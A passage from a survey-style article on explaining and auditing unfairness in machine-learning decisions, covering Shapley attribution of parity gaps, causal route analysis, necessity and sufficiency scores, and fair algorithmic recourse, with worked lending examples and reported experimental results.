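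A feature's contribution to the gap can't be used to predict how much the gap would shrink if the groups no longer differed on that feature. Equalising incomes would leave a gap of 0.10 from debt alone, a reduction of 0.10, although income's contribution is 0.125. Equalising debts would reduce the gap by 0.05, although debt's contribution is 0.075. Splitting the overlap between income and debt evenly is a convention that no experiment could show to be right or wrong.

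Swapping features between people can also create impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's outputs for these records still affect the explanation. Begley and colleagues note that it would be more natural to draw the missing values from people who resemble the applicant on the features that stay fixed. But this would change what the method measures, because if postcode predicts income, postcode would be assigned part of the gap even if the lender's rule ignored it.

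### Low importance does not make a model fair

Before anyone attributed disparities to features, a common shortcut was to check how much importance a model gave to the protected attribute. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 papers on explanation and fairness and found that some treat low importance as a guarantee of equal rates of favourable decisions, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates.

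Measuring the importance of group membership isn't enough to diagnose a disparity. In the invented lender's rule, group membership has an importance of zero, yet income and debt still produce a parity gap of 0.2. Galhotra and colleagues cite a real example from the Wall Street Journal, in which an online retailer adjusted its prices based on how close customers lived to competitors' stores. The pricing algorithm didn't use income, but it disadvantaged people with lower incomes because they tended to live further from those stores.

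Low importance for group membership isn't necessary for fairness, because base rates can differ between groups. When one group has lower scores on average, a lender that wants equal approval rates has to take group membership into account. The invented lender could lower the protected group's threshold from 20 to 16. This would approve two more people because of their group membership and bring the parity gap to zero, although the equal-opportunity gap would then favour the protected group by 0.2. An auditor who looked only at the importance of group membership would pass the original rule and fail the new one, even though only the new one is fair by parity.

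Begley and colleagues tested the shortcut on a neural network trained on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. Following Dimanov and others, they trained the network further with a penalty for any change in its output when only a person's recorded sex changed. Afterwards, sex had no influence on the output and its Shapley value was zero. But the retrained network made the same prediction as the original for over 98% of people, and the parity gap had fallen only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and relationship (whether someone is a husband or wife, for example) had risen, replacing that of sex.

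Another of their experiments shows the opposite case. They corrected the original network so that its parity gap became small, then divided the remaining gap among the features. The contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly cancelled those of marital status and the other features. The corrected network was fairer by this measure because it used sex, so a low importance for sex would have been a bad sign.

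If changing only the protected attribute never changes a model's output, we can conclude only that the model doesn't use that attribute directly. That is enough for people whose standard of fairness forbids only direct use. Deck and colleagues cite the objection that this standard treats all other differences between groups as the result of personal choices and ignores structural injustice.

### What attributing the gap repairs

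Dividing the gap itself among the features partly fixes this problem. Retraining can move contributions from sex to marital status, but it can't reduce their total unless it also reduces the gap. Begley and colleagues conclude that nobody can hide unfairness by manipulating the explanations of individual features. Checking the total will indeed show that something is wrong, but a reader who looks only at the bar for sex will still be misled.

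The sum of the contributions can also understate the disparity in decisions, because it equals the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Suppose a model gives every comparison applicant a probability of 0.51 and every protected applicant 0.49, and the lender approves everyone above 0.5. The contributions add up to 0.02, but the parity gap is 1. An auditor can avoid this by using the final decisions as $f(x)$ instead of the probabilities.

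Attribution doesn't determine which contributions are acceptable, either. In the Adult experiment, marital status contributed more to the network's accuracy than any other feature and was also a major source of the gap. Seeing both figures helps a developer weigh the feature's benefit against its harm, but the developer still has to decide whether a model should judge people by marital status. The household incomes in the Adult records make that decision harder. *The Attribution Impossibility* also implies that when features are closely correlated, the attribution may change each time the developer retrains the model.

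### Dividing a gap among causal routes

Begley and colleagues' method ignores how features influence one another. The effect is easiest to see with average margins (income minus debt), because the contributions to them add up. Suppose the protected group's average margin is 7 lower. Its members earn 4 less, and people borrow an extra 0.5 for every 1 less they earn. The group also owes 1 more for other reasons, such as higher interest rates.

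| Route from group to margin | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Group → income → margin | 4 |
| Group → income → debt → margin | 2 |
| Group → debt → margin | 1 |

Dividing the total difference of 7 among the features assigns 4 to income and 3 to debt. But raising the protected group's incomes would reduce the difference by 6, because the group would also borrow less. A lender that relied on the feature shares would underestimate how much of the difference depends on income.

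Pan and colleagues divide the gap among the routes themselves. They had public health in mind, where a racial difference in COVID-19 outcomes might run through poverty or through food insecurity, each of which calls for a different policy. Their method takes three steps:

1. Find every route in the causal graph by which information about the group can reach the prediction.
2. Fit an equation that predicts each feature on these routes from the features just before it, plus an error term for everything else about the person.
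3. Let the person's real group affect the prediction along some routes and a randomly drawn group along the rest. Add the routes in different orders and average what each one contributes, as with features.

Some of the routes don't start from the protected attribute. If that attribute is region, for instance, education might influence both where people live and whether they get a loan. Earlier research usually left such routes out. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) describes work that defines a model as fair if the protected attribute has little or no effect along objectionable routes. With Pan and colleagues' method, someone still has to decide which routes are objectionable.

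They tested it on the Adult and COMPAS data and on a health survey of 14,704 Americans, where the model predicted whether someone would survive for 15 years. These are some of the contributions, in percentage points, for models trained without a fairness constraint. Positive figures favour men in the Adult data and white people in the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Route between group and prediction | Contribution |
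|---|---|---|
| Adult | Marital status | 11.6 |
| Adult | Working hours | 2.4 |
| Adult | Marital status → relationship | −3.1 |
| COMPAS | Age | 10.9 |
| COMPAS | Prior crimes | 6.6 |
| COMPAS | Age → prior crimes | −1.7 |
| Health survey | Poverty and food assistance | 3.2 |
| Health survey | Blood pressure | 1.3 |
| Health survey | Poverty and food assistance → sedimentation rate | 0.3 |

The last row shows what tracing routes adds to a list of features. Sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation, contributes about 0.9 points in total. Roughly a third of that starts with poverty, but the list alone would record it as a purely medical difference.

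In theory, the contributions add up exactly to the parity gap. In tests, the total missed the gap by 7% or 10% on Adult and by 6% or 15% on COMPAS, depending on the type of model. An older method that estimates the effect of each route separately missed by 23% to 29% on Adult and by 59% to 66% on COMPAS. The proof that the total is exact requires error terms that carry no information about the group, and the fitted equations probably didn't remove all of that information. Pan and colleagues also approximated the averages by random sampling, which may have added to the error.

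### When the causal graph is wrong

All of this depends on the graph. If heavy debts kept people in worse jobs, rather than low pay leading to debt, raising incomes would leave debts unchanged and remove only 4 of the 7 in the margin example. The same records could fit either explanation. When the direction of a link is unknown, Pan and colleagues merge the features involved into one. This avoids a false claim but gives less detail, since merging income and debt would leave a single contribution of 7.

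For COMPAS, a program learned the graph from the data, and some of the links were then corrected. The largest contribution to the disparity comes from a path drawn from race to age to the prediction, but race can't change anyone's age. The association between race and age more likely reflects whom the police arrest, so a remedy would have to start with how the records were created.

The method also assumes faithfulness, which means that no two effects cancel exactly. Suppose members of the protected group earn less for the same work but make up exactly the difference by working longer hours. Income would look unrelated to group, so a program learning the graph from data could leave out the direct link between them, and the explanation would then omit the lower pay.

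Different analyses of the same dataset can also point to different sources. The 2026 system in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* analysed recorded incomes in the Adult data and attributed about 16 of 19 points of the gap to a direct effect of gender. Pan and colleagues analysed a model that doesn't receive gender as an input, so gender can't directly affect its predictions, and marital status accounts for most of the gap instead. The results don't contradict each other, but a direct effect in the records is a reason to investigate employers or the census, while the route through marital status is also something the model's developer can change.

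### Was a feature necessary or sufficient?

LEWIS, the method of Galhotra and colleagues, doesn't divide the gap at all. It estimates how often a feature made the difference to a decision. Let $x$ be a better value of a feature $X$ and $x'$ a worse one, and let $o$ stand for an approval and $o'$ for a refusal. The necessity and sufficiency scores are

$$\text{NEC} = P(o'_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid x, o) \qquad \text{SUF} = P(o_{X \leftarrow x} \mid x', o')$$

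where the subscript means "if $X$ had this value". Necessity is the probability that an approved person with the better value would have been refused with the worse one. Sufficiency is the probability that a refused person with the worse value would have been approved with the better one.

Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the scores have to come from past decisions. If improving the feature never hurts an applicant and nothing else influences both the feature and the decision, they become

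$$\text{NEC} = \frac{P(o \mid x) - P(o \mid x')}{P(o \mid x)} \qquad \text{SUF} = \frac{P(o \mid x) - P(o \mid x')}{P(o' \mid x')}$$

Suppose a bank approves 80% of high earners and 50% of low earners. Of 100 high earners, 80 get a loan, but only 50 would have got one on a low income. A high income was therefore necessary for 30 of the 80 loans, so the necessity score is 30/80, or 0.375. Of 100 low earners, the bank refuses 50, and 30 of those would have got a loan on a high income, so the sufficiency score is 30/50, or 0.6.

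Both scores can be wrong if a third factor is related to both income and approval. Suppose the bank ignores income and approves 90% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones. If 80% of high earners are older but only 20% of low earners are, the approval rates are again 80% and 50%. The formulas still give 0.375 and 0.6, although income had no effect on any decision. With a causal graph that includes age, LEWIS compares high and low earners of the same age, and both scores fall to zero.

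Without a graph, LEWIS assumes that no such factor exists. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) points out that this assumption is likely false. Galhotra and colleagues reply that other explanation methods also rest on causal assumptions, often unstated. That is a fair defence of LEWIS against those methods, but a score of 0.6 is still wrong for the bank that ignores income.

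The assumption that improvement never hurts seems less fragile. In a test on synthetic data, Galhotra and colleagues made the effect of age violate it. The scores stayed within 5% of the true values as long as the probability they used to measure the violation was below 0.25. With real data they had no true scores to compare against, so they checked whether the results agreed with earlier studies and common sense.

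One way LEWIS can diagnose unfairness is by comparing a feature's scores between groups. For the COMPAS software's output, prior crimes and juvenile crimes had higher sufficiency scores for Black defendants than for white ones. Galhotra and colleagues concluded that additional crimes on the record hurt Black defendants more than white defendants, and that having fewer crimes helped white defendants more.

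The second is to calculate the scores for the protected attribute itself, including its effects through other features. If necessity and sufficiency are both zero, the model is counterfactually fair, since a change of group would not have changed anyone's decision. This avoids mistaking low importance for fairness. In another test on invented data, age and sex affected a credit score only through people's savings and account status. SHAP, the standard Shapley method for predictions, gave age and sex values close to zero. LEWIS detected their influence, but only because it had the right graph. Leaving out the link from sex to savings would have hidden part of the effect.

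### Groups near the bottom of a ranking

A disparity in a ranking may affect a group that nobody thought to check. *Dexer* (Moskovitch, Li and Jagadish, 2023) is a system that finds groups with too few members among the top $k$ places and uses Shapley values to explain why. *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (2023), by the same researchers, describes a method for this. The method trains a second model to imitate the ranking, calculates Shapley values for each member of an under-represented group, and averages them. A chart then compares the group with the top $k$ on the features that matter most.

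Li and colleagues ranked 395 Portuguese students by final maths grade alone, then used Shapley values to explain why students whose mothers had no more than a primary education were under-represented at the top. The final grade correctly received by far the largest value, but earlier grades and the mother's education wrongly received some credit too, although the ranking used neither. Li and colleagues attribute the credit for earlier grades to their close correlation with the final grade. They suggest that the mother's education receives credit partly because everyone in the group has the same value for it, so its effects don't cancel out in the average.

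The method works without a causal graph, so it can't show whether the mother's education affects grades or only accompanies something else that does. It explains the group's positions in the ranking rather than its shortage of places, and the method's values don't add up to that shortage. The 2024 table lists Dexer's fairness type as "exposure", but the system counts how many members of a group reach the top $k$, not how much attention they receive. *RankSHAP* (2024), which presents a general method for explaining rankings, lists its assumption that features are independent as a limitation.

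### Tests that start where the gap is zero

Attribution starts from a gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, but a model can treat groups differently even when those rates are equal. Ferrara's 2026 thesis includes a test for this, the Equal Treatment Inspector. It calculates Shapley values for each person's prediction and trains a second classifier to predict the person's group from those values alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the explanations differ between the groups.

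This test is strict enough to flag a lender that applies the same rule to everyone and approves them all. Suppose everyone in the comparison group earns 50 and owes 30, while everyone in the protected group earns 30 and owes 10. They all have a margin of 20, so the invented lender approves them. Compared with the average applicant, income adds 10 to the margin in the comparison group and subtracts 10 in the protected group, and debt does the reverse. The inspector could identify everyone's group perfectly from these contributions. Ferrara's definition of equal treatment rules out indirect as well as direct dependence on group, so this counts as a violation. Someone who takes equal treatment to mean applying one rule to everyone would call it a false alarm.

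Ferrara also presents CONDOR, a test for rankings whose scoring rule is secret. It uses each person's features, group and position in the ranking. The test removes what the features explain about group and position, then checks whether group and position are still related. If they are, people with the same relevant features rank differently depending on their group. The result depends on which features the auditor includes. If the auditor includes salary, for example, the test would miss the effects of discriminatory pay that the ranking passes on.

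## Recourse and its unequal cost

An auditor may find that debt accounts for most of a lender's parity gap, but a refused applicant still needs a way to get a loan. Recourse is meant to provide one. The applicant may be unable to achieve the record that a counterfactual explanation describes, even though the explanation can look like a list of actions.

### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

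Nobody can change an immutable feature such as race. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that people can change some other features only indirectly. A credit score rises when someone earns or saves more, but nobody can set it, whereas people can add to a bank balance directly. If a feature can't change, its causes can't either, so immutable race implies immutable birthplace, which the paper treats as a cause of race.

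Even features that people can change rarely change alone. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, someone earns \$75,000, has \$25,000 in the bank, and needs their salary plus five times their savings to reach \$225,000. Changing one feature at a time, they could raise their salary to \$100,000 or their savings to \$30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a salary of \$85,000 would be enough, because it would also add \$3,000 to their savings. The raise in the salary-only counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

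The distance to a counterfactual can also understate the effort needed. A counterfactual for a model of rice yields might place a paddy on higher ground, but temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the move might not improve the predicted yield at all. Karimi and colleagues proved that copying the changes in a counterfactual generally produces the intended record only if the changed features have no effect on the others. A person could keep the other features fixed, for example by spending an entire raise so that savings stay the same, but this can take effort that the distance doesn't measure.

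### The cheapest intervention

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest record. For a model $f$ and a person with features $x$, they solve

$$A^* = \arg\min_{A} \; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_A) \neq f(x)$$

where $A$ runs over the actions open to the person and $x_A$ is the record that would result. Predicting $x_A$ takes a structural causal model. The steps are the same as for counterfactual fairness, except that one changes the features the person acts on instead of their group. A feature $i$ that the person doesn't act on becomes

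$$x_{A,i} = x_i + g_i(\text{causes after the action}) - g_i(\text{causes before it})$$

where $g_i$ is the equation that links the feature to its causes.

Suppose an applicant to the invented lender earns 40 and owes 26, which leaves a margin of 14, 6 short of the required 20. If debt stays fixed, the applicant needs to earn 6 more. If each extra unit of income also cuts debt by half a unit, earning 4 more is enough, because debt falls to 24 and the margin rises to 20.

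| Effect of one extra unit of income on debt | Extra income needed | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 | 4 | Earn 4 more |
| None | 6 | Earn 6 more or repay 6 |
| Rises by 0.5, for example to pay for a car to commute | 12 | Repay 6 |

The nearest counterfactual is the same in every row because it ignores the link between income and debt. An applicant in the last row who earned 6 more would also owe 3 more and would be refused again. Two people with identical records can therefore need different raises to be approved. Someone who can use the raise to pay down debt needs 4, while someone who has to support relatives with it needs 6.

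An action may replace the usual causes of a feature or add to them. Someone who borrows from family to top up their savings can go on saving from their salary, and Karimi and colleagues model this as an addition. In the lending example, an applicant could earn 2 more, which cuts debt by 1, and repay another 3, for a total cost of 5. If repaying debt replaced the effect of income on debt, the applicant would still earn 2 more but would have to repay 4, for a total cost of 6.

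Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on the German credit data. The model classified a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow \$1,938 over 24 months as a risk. In his nearest counterfactual, he was six years older. The intervention that took the least effort was to wait one year and ask for \$800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than the counterfactual. Across 50 refused customers, following the counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than the interventions with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures are predictions, because Karimi and colleagues estimated the causal equations from the data and did not observe customers following the advice.

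### Equal decisions, unequal recourse

A model can treat two groups alike in its decisions and still leave the refused members of one group much further from approval. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a bank issues a credit card to anyone whose income is above a threshold. Both groups' incomes are centred on the threshold, but one group's are spread twice as widely. Half of each group gets a card and every decision is correct, so the parity and equal-opportunity gaps are both zero. If the narrower group's incomes have a standard deviation of 1, its refused members fall short of the threshold by about 0.8 on average, compared with 1.6 in the other group.

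The bank is also counterfactually fair in the sense of Kusner and colleagues. In this example, changing a person's group would double or halve their distance from the threshold but never move them across it, so no decision would change. It would, however, change the effort a refused person needs to reverse the decision. Standards for decisions don't measure this effort because they treat people as fixed, whereas recourse assumes people can change their situation.

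Equal recourse doesn't guarantee equal decisions either. The invented lender's refused applicants fall short by an average of 7 in the protected group and 3 in the comparison group. If the lender lowers the protected group's threshold from 20 to 13, it approves three more people, and the remaining three fall short by 1, 3 and 5, an average of 3. The averages now match, but the protected group has seven approvals and the comparison group has six, so the parity gap has changed from 0.2 in the comparison group's favor to 0.1 in the protected group's favor.

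### Equalising distance during training

Matching those averages is the aim of Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*. They train a classifier to be as accurate as possible under the constraint

$$|\bar{r}_{\text{protected}} - \bar{r}_{\text{comparison}}| \leq \epsilon$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average distance of a group's refused members from the decision boundary, which is the group's burden. They argue that recourse matters because it gives people agency, and that a system shouldn't offer one group real opportunities and another only token ones.

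For support vector machines, the method adds a penalty proportional to the difference in distance. The penalty depends on who gets refused, which depends on the classifier. Training therefore proceeds in rounds, each using the refusals from the previous classifier.

The researchers tested this on samples of 5,000 people from one credit dataset and 1,000 from each of three other datasets. They held back a fifth of each sample for testing. The table shows the average reduction in the difference between groups.

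| Dataset and attribute | Linear: training, test | Polynomial: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, gender | 80%, 0% | 91%, 23% |
| Credit card default, marriage | 52%, 29% | 51%, 50% |
| COMPAS, gender | 84%, 16% | 99%, 23% |
| Financial distress, age | 90%, 9% | 100%, 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, but most of the improvement disappeared on new people. The COMPAS sample had 402 features for about 800 training records, so a classifier could easily equalise distances among the people in its training data without doing so for anyone else.

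A second version works with models whose boundary has no simple formula. It estimates distances with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each prediction, and gives refused people less weight the further they are from approval. Retraining with these weights moves the boundary towards the refused people. On test data this cut the difference by 14% to 100%, though accuracy fell by around 7% in some cases. With a logistic regression on the financial distress data, the reduction was 20% in training and 100% in testing. A method shouldn't work five times better on test data than on training data, so at least some of these figures are probably noise from small test sets.

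Gupta and colleagues measured only recourse and accuracy in their experiments, and left the interaction between recourse and fair decisions to later work. Their results therefore don't support Popoola and Sheppard's statement that models trained this way also became fairer by traditional measures.

They considered an easier alternative: leaving the classifier alone and choosing advice so that the recommended changes cost both groups the same. They rejected it because anyone advised to make an unnecessarily costly change could ignore the advice and make a less costly one. The real difference in cost comes from where the classifier's decision boundary lies, so removing it requires moving the boundary.

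### The same cost in another group

Distance misses differences that come from causes. Suppose extra income reduces debt for comparison applicants but not for protected ones. Two applicants who earn 40 and owe 26, one from each group, are both at a distance of 6, but the comparison applicant needs only 4. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace distance with the cost of the cheapest intervention, $r$, and compare the groups' averages. They also propose a stricter standard for individuals:

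$$\Delta_{\text{ind}} = \max_{v,\,a} \; | r(v) - r(v_a) |$$

Here $v$ is a refused person and $v_a$ is that person as they would have been in group $a$, under the causal model. Recourse is fair if the largest difference is zero. If membership of the protected group changes only the link between income and debt, the protected applicant's cost is 6 and their counterpart's is 4, a difference of 2.

Averages can hide such differences. In an extreme example from the paper, a coin flip decides each person's outcome, and changing the person's group would reverse it. Both groups have the same average cost, but every refused person would have been approved in the other group.

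A model can satisfy the individual standard by using only features that group membership doesn't influence, as long as the available actions and their costs are also the same in both groups. That condition fails if law or custom keeps one group out of certain jobs. Restricting the features can also discard most of the useful information. If group membership affects both income and debt, the invented lender would have no features left to use.

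Another way is to use only the part of each feature that group membership doesn't explain. If the protected group earns 3 less because of group membership, the lender could judge people by how far their income is above or below what the causal model predicts for their group. The researchers compared these approaches on simulated data with three features that influence one another. All the classifiers in the table below are support vector machines, and the last three columns show differences in recourse.

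| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance | Average causal cost | Largest individual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all features and group | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Uses all features but not group | 89.4% | 1.61 | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Uses only features unaffected by group | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Adds the unexplained parts of other features | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

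Removing group membership from the inputs didn't help. Equalising distance reduced accuracy far more here than in Gupta and colleagues' own tests, though on simulated data with a curved boundary the drop was less than one percentage point. The last row is an upper bound, because the classifier received the true background factors, which are known only in simulations.

That row also has a difference of 0.70 in average causal cost between the groups, which is probably sampling error rather than evidence that fairness to individuals can leave groups unequal. In this simulation, the background factors have the same distribution in both groups and alone determine each person's decision and cost, so the averages would match in a large enough population. The researchers measured only 50 refused people per group, and the other group figures in the table are likely to be just as imprecise.

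They then studied the Adult data, taking ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of eight groups defined by sex, age and nationality. The largest individual difference, 61.53, was for an older woman from outside the United States who worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost action was to increase her hours to 92, at a cost of 67.0. If she had been an American man in the same age group, her education and job would also have been different, and she could have obtained a favourable prediction by going to professional school, at a cost of 5.5.

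The size of this difference comes mostly from the units. Each extra hour of work per week counts as 1, so 67 more hours count as 67, while several years of education count as about 5. If ten hours counted as one unit, her cost would be at most 6.7, close to his. The example shows that the lowest-cost recourse under the model varies with group membership, but the number is a poor measure of how much harder her route would be.

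Von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest changing people's circumstances instead of the classifier. In the credit card example, the government could pay 1.5 to everyone in the more widely spread group whose income is more than 1.5 below the threshold. The recipients would still be refused, but they would be closer to approval. The difference in average shortfall between the groups would fall from about 0.8 to 0.12. A subsidy puts the cost on society, whereas retraining the classifier puts it on the bank, which may have to accept people it would otherwise refuse.

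The 2024 table codes both methods as "post-hoc" and "black-box", but those labels are accurate only for how the methods measure recourse in a finished model. Fragkathoulas and colleagues say that both methods also change the classifier.

### Fair advice from an unchanged model

*Fair Recourse for All*, published in January 2026, leaves the classifier alone and generates a short list of actions for everyone to choose from. "Post-hoc" and "black-box" would describe it accurately. It takes its criteria from FACTS for subgroups. The individual criterion lets each person pick whichever action works for them, and requires similar success rates in the two groups:

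$$\left| \frac{|\{x \in G_0 : \exists a \in A,\, h(a(x)) = 1\}|}{|G_0|} - \frac{|\{x \in G_1 : \exists a \in A,\, h(a(x)) = 1\}|}{|G_1|} \right| \leq \epsilon$$

The group criterion is equal effectiveness with one action for everyone. Equal choice uses a threshold of 60%, and a hybrid version combines it with the individual criterion.

Even the individual criterion compares groups, so it can hold when two nearly identical people receive very different advice. This makes it a much weaker standard than von Kügelgen and colleagues' comparison of one person with their counterpart.

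The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It starts with a list of up to five actions and changes one number at a time, such as the increase in working hours in the second action. The reward rises with the success rate and the number of usable actions, and falls with the difference between groups and the size of the changes. The search stops when it reaches set targets, including a difference of at most 10 percentage points. (The printed reward for equal choice subtracts the number of usable actions, although the text describes this term as a way to encourage variety, so anyone who implements it should check the sign.)

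The researchers first trained the classifiers under a fairness constraint, because fair-looking advice could otherwise make an unfair model look fair. These are the percentages of people in each group for whom the actions worked.

| Dataset and attribute | Individual | Group | Equal choice | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, gender | 87, 83 | 76, 79 | 61.6, 61.1 | 85, 86 |
| Adult, race | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97.5, 98.5 | 99, 100 |
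| SSL (criminal justice), gender | 98, 94 | 98, 94 | 98, 92 | 98, 92 |

When the researchers split each dataset into three clusters of similar people and generated separate actions for each cluster, success rates mostly stayed high. The largest difference between groups was 11.1 points, slightly over the limit. Both groups always had the same number of usable actions in the equal-choice and hybrid tests.

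NiCE, an existing method with no fairness objective, found a working change for everyone in both groups on all three datasets, so equal success rates are less impressive than they seem. But NiCE calculates a separate change for each person. The new method's contribution is to come close to NiCE's success rates with a handful of shared actions.

Those shared actions sometimes require much larger changes. On the Adult data, the hybrid version's changes were less than half as large as NiCE's, but on the SSL data they were larger. There, on a scale from 0 to 1, NiCE's changes averaged 0.051 for one group and 0.101 for the other, while the hybrid version's averaged 0.280 and 0.264. The hybrid version made the groups more equal by recommending larger changes to both.

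The invented lender shows how the criteria allow this. If its list contains improvements of 8 and 12, everyone in both groups has an action that works. An improvement of 8 works for four of the six refused protected applicants and all four comparison applicants, so each group has two usable actions. The lender passes every criterion, yet nobody in the comparison group needs an improvement of more than 5, and the average shortfall is still 7 for the protected group and 3 for the comparison group. Gupta and colleagues' objection applies here because applicants who discover that a smaller improvement is enough will choose it, and the protected group will still need larger improvements on average.

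The method also has no causal model. It treats a person's age at their latest arrest as something they can change, and on the Alzheimer's data it changes cognitive test scores. Karimi and colleagues would put those scores in the same category as credit scores, because a treatment might improve them but a patient can't act on them directly.

*Fair Recourse for All* counts successes and choices instead of comparing costs across groups. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) also focuses on opportunities, requiring that groups have the same opportunities to obtain each outcome. An auditor can restrict that comparison to people who received the same decision, such as a refusal.

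### Unknown causes and personal costs

Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) uses their method to measure the effort each person needs. It lists the method's assumptions: no hidden common causes, background factors that add to the effects of the other causes, and a complete set of invertible equations.

Defenders of causal recourse reply that advice taken straight from a counterfactual also rests on a causal assumption, namely that features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed at no cost. This assumption is usually false, and few users know they are relying on it. The reply is fair, but a wrong causal model can do more harm than using no causal model. Suppose a lender wrongly believes that extra income reduces debt. An applicant who follows its advice to earn 4 more will end up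 2 short, whereas the advice taken straight from the counterfactual, to earn 6 more, would have worked.

Several approaches need less knowledge. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that one can learn a causal model from data if there are no hidden common causes, an assumption that may be unrealistic. It also describes an approach that only bounds an action's expected effect. LEWIS uses past decisions and a causal graph without the exact equations. A developer who wants to remove every feature that group membership influences also needs only a graph. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, estimated equations led to mostly the same patterns as the true ones, but they had no hidden causes by design.

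However, more data won't settle whether the individual standard is met, because that depends on what a person's record would have been in another group, which no one can observe.

Costs are even harder to specify, because they differ between people with the same record and causal model. Earning 4 more may take one applicant a few extra shifts and be impossible for another who cares for a sick parent. Karimi and colleagues' formula allows a different cost for each person, but someone has to supply it, and they leave open whether costs should be personal or shared across a population.

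Gupta and colleagues include a cost for each feature but set all of them to 1 in their experiments. Their formula would need correcting before anyone used other values, because it multiplies a person's features by the costs and then measures the distance to the original boundary. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 20 is on the invented lender's boundary, but if income cost twice as much to change, the formula would use an income of 80 and place them far from it.

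Recourse advice can also become outdated. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated people acting on recourse over time under a classifier that uses Gupta and colleagues' penalty. In one run, people initially had to raise one of two features to get a favourable outcome, but by the fifteenth step they had to lower both, so anyone who had spent the intervening time raising that feature would have moved it in the wrong direction.

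## Using explanations to reduce unfairness

Mitigation is work for the people who run the model, whereas recourse leaves most of the work to refused applicants. Twelve of the 21 entries in the 2024 table have mitigation as a goal. But knowing where a disparity comes from doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. Suppose an attribution assigns part of the invented lender's parity gap to debt, and the lender responds by ignoring debt. If three of the refused protected applicants earn less than 20 and everyone else earns at least 20, the lender would then approve seven people in the protected group and all ten in the comparison group, and the gap would grow from 0.2 to 0.3.

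An explanation leads to a repair only if it identifies something that someone can change, and if changing it reduces the unfairness with acceptable trade-offs. Most explanations describe the model as it is, so they can't show what the change would do, and someone has to make it and measure the unfairness again. Even Gopher's estimates were checked by retraining models.

### Where to make the change

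When an explanation identifies harmful training records, as Gopher's does, the natural response is to edit the data, but this works only if someone then retrains the model. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2024 method that edits data until the explanations for two groups have nearly the same distribution, without retraining the model. Because the model's decisions stay the same, this could equalise the explanations but not close a parity gap.

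A developer can also add a penalty to the training loss. Equalizing recourse penalizes differences between groups in people's distance from approval, and other methods penalize a model for relying on sensitive features.

The last option is to change the trained model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. For example, GNNUERS deletes links from the input data of a frozen recommender. Fragkathoulas and colleagues define pre-processing as modifying the input data, which could mean either the training records or the data that a finished model receives; only changing the first requires retraining.

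### Erasing features from a recommender

CEF, the method in *Explainable Fairness in Recommendation*, alters a recommender's inputs. The recommender uses features that people mention in reviews, such as chicken or screen size. One table records how much each user cares about each feature, and another records how well each item does on it. Exposure is unfair because the most popular 20% of items receive nearly all the recommendations.

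CEF considers one feature at a time and searches for a change $\Delta$ to its values that minimises

$$\Psi^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta\|$$

where $\Psi$ measures how far the two groups of items are from getting exposure in proportion to their numbers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for larger changes. It then ranks the features by

$$\text{score} = \text{fairness gained} - \beta \times \text{size of the change}$$

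Suppose a change of size 0.3 to "chicken" narrows the difference in exposure by 0.08, while a change of size 0.8 to "cheese" narrows it by 0.10. If $\beta$ is 0.1, chicken scores 0.05 and cheese scores 0.02, so chicken ranks higher even though the change to cheese improves fairness more.

When CEF ranks the features, it uses the size of the change as a proxy for lost usefulness, which it doesn't measure. The recommender learned to work with the original values, so moving further from them will probably make its recommendations worse. Even a small change can affect many values. In the data from Yelp, a review site, changing a single feature means adjusting a value for each of 12,028 users and 20,181 items.

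To test the ranking, the researchers erased the top features from the inputs without retraining the recommender. The table shows the share of top-five places that went to less popular items and the usefulness of the recommendations (NDCG, out of 100) after erasing 20 features. The first row is calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

| Features erased | Yelp | Electronics | CDs and vinyl |
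|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4%, 17.2 | 5.2%, 16.4 | 7.0%, 23.2 |
| Random choice | 5.2%, 15.7 | 5.3%, 15.3 | 7.6%, 21.8 |
| Chosen by Shapley values | 8.3%, 15.7 | 5.0%, 16.5 | 6.9%, 22.2 |
| Chosen by CEF | 10.2%, 16.3 | 10.3%, 14.1 | 7.4%, 23.0 |

On Yelp, CEF's choice was better than the alternatives on both measures. On the electronics data, it doubled the share of less popular items but reduced usefulness by about 14%, and on CDs and vinyl it changed very little. Erasing random features also raised the share on all three datasets, so an increase alone doesn't show that the features in an explanation cause the unfairness.

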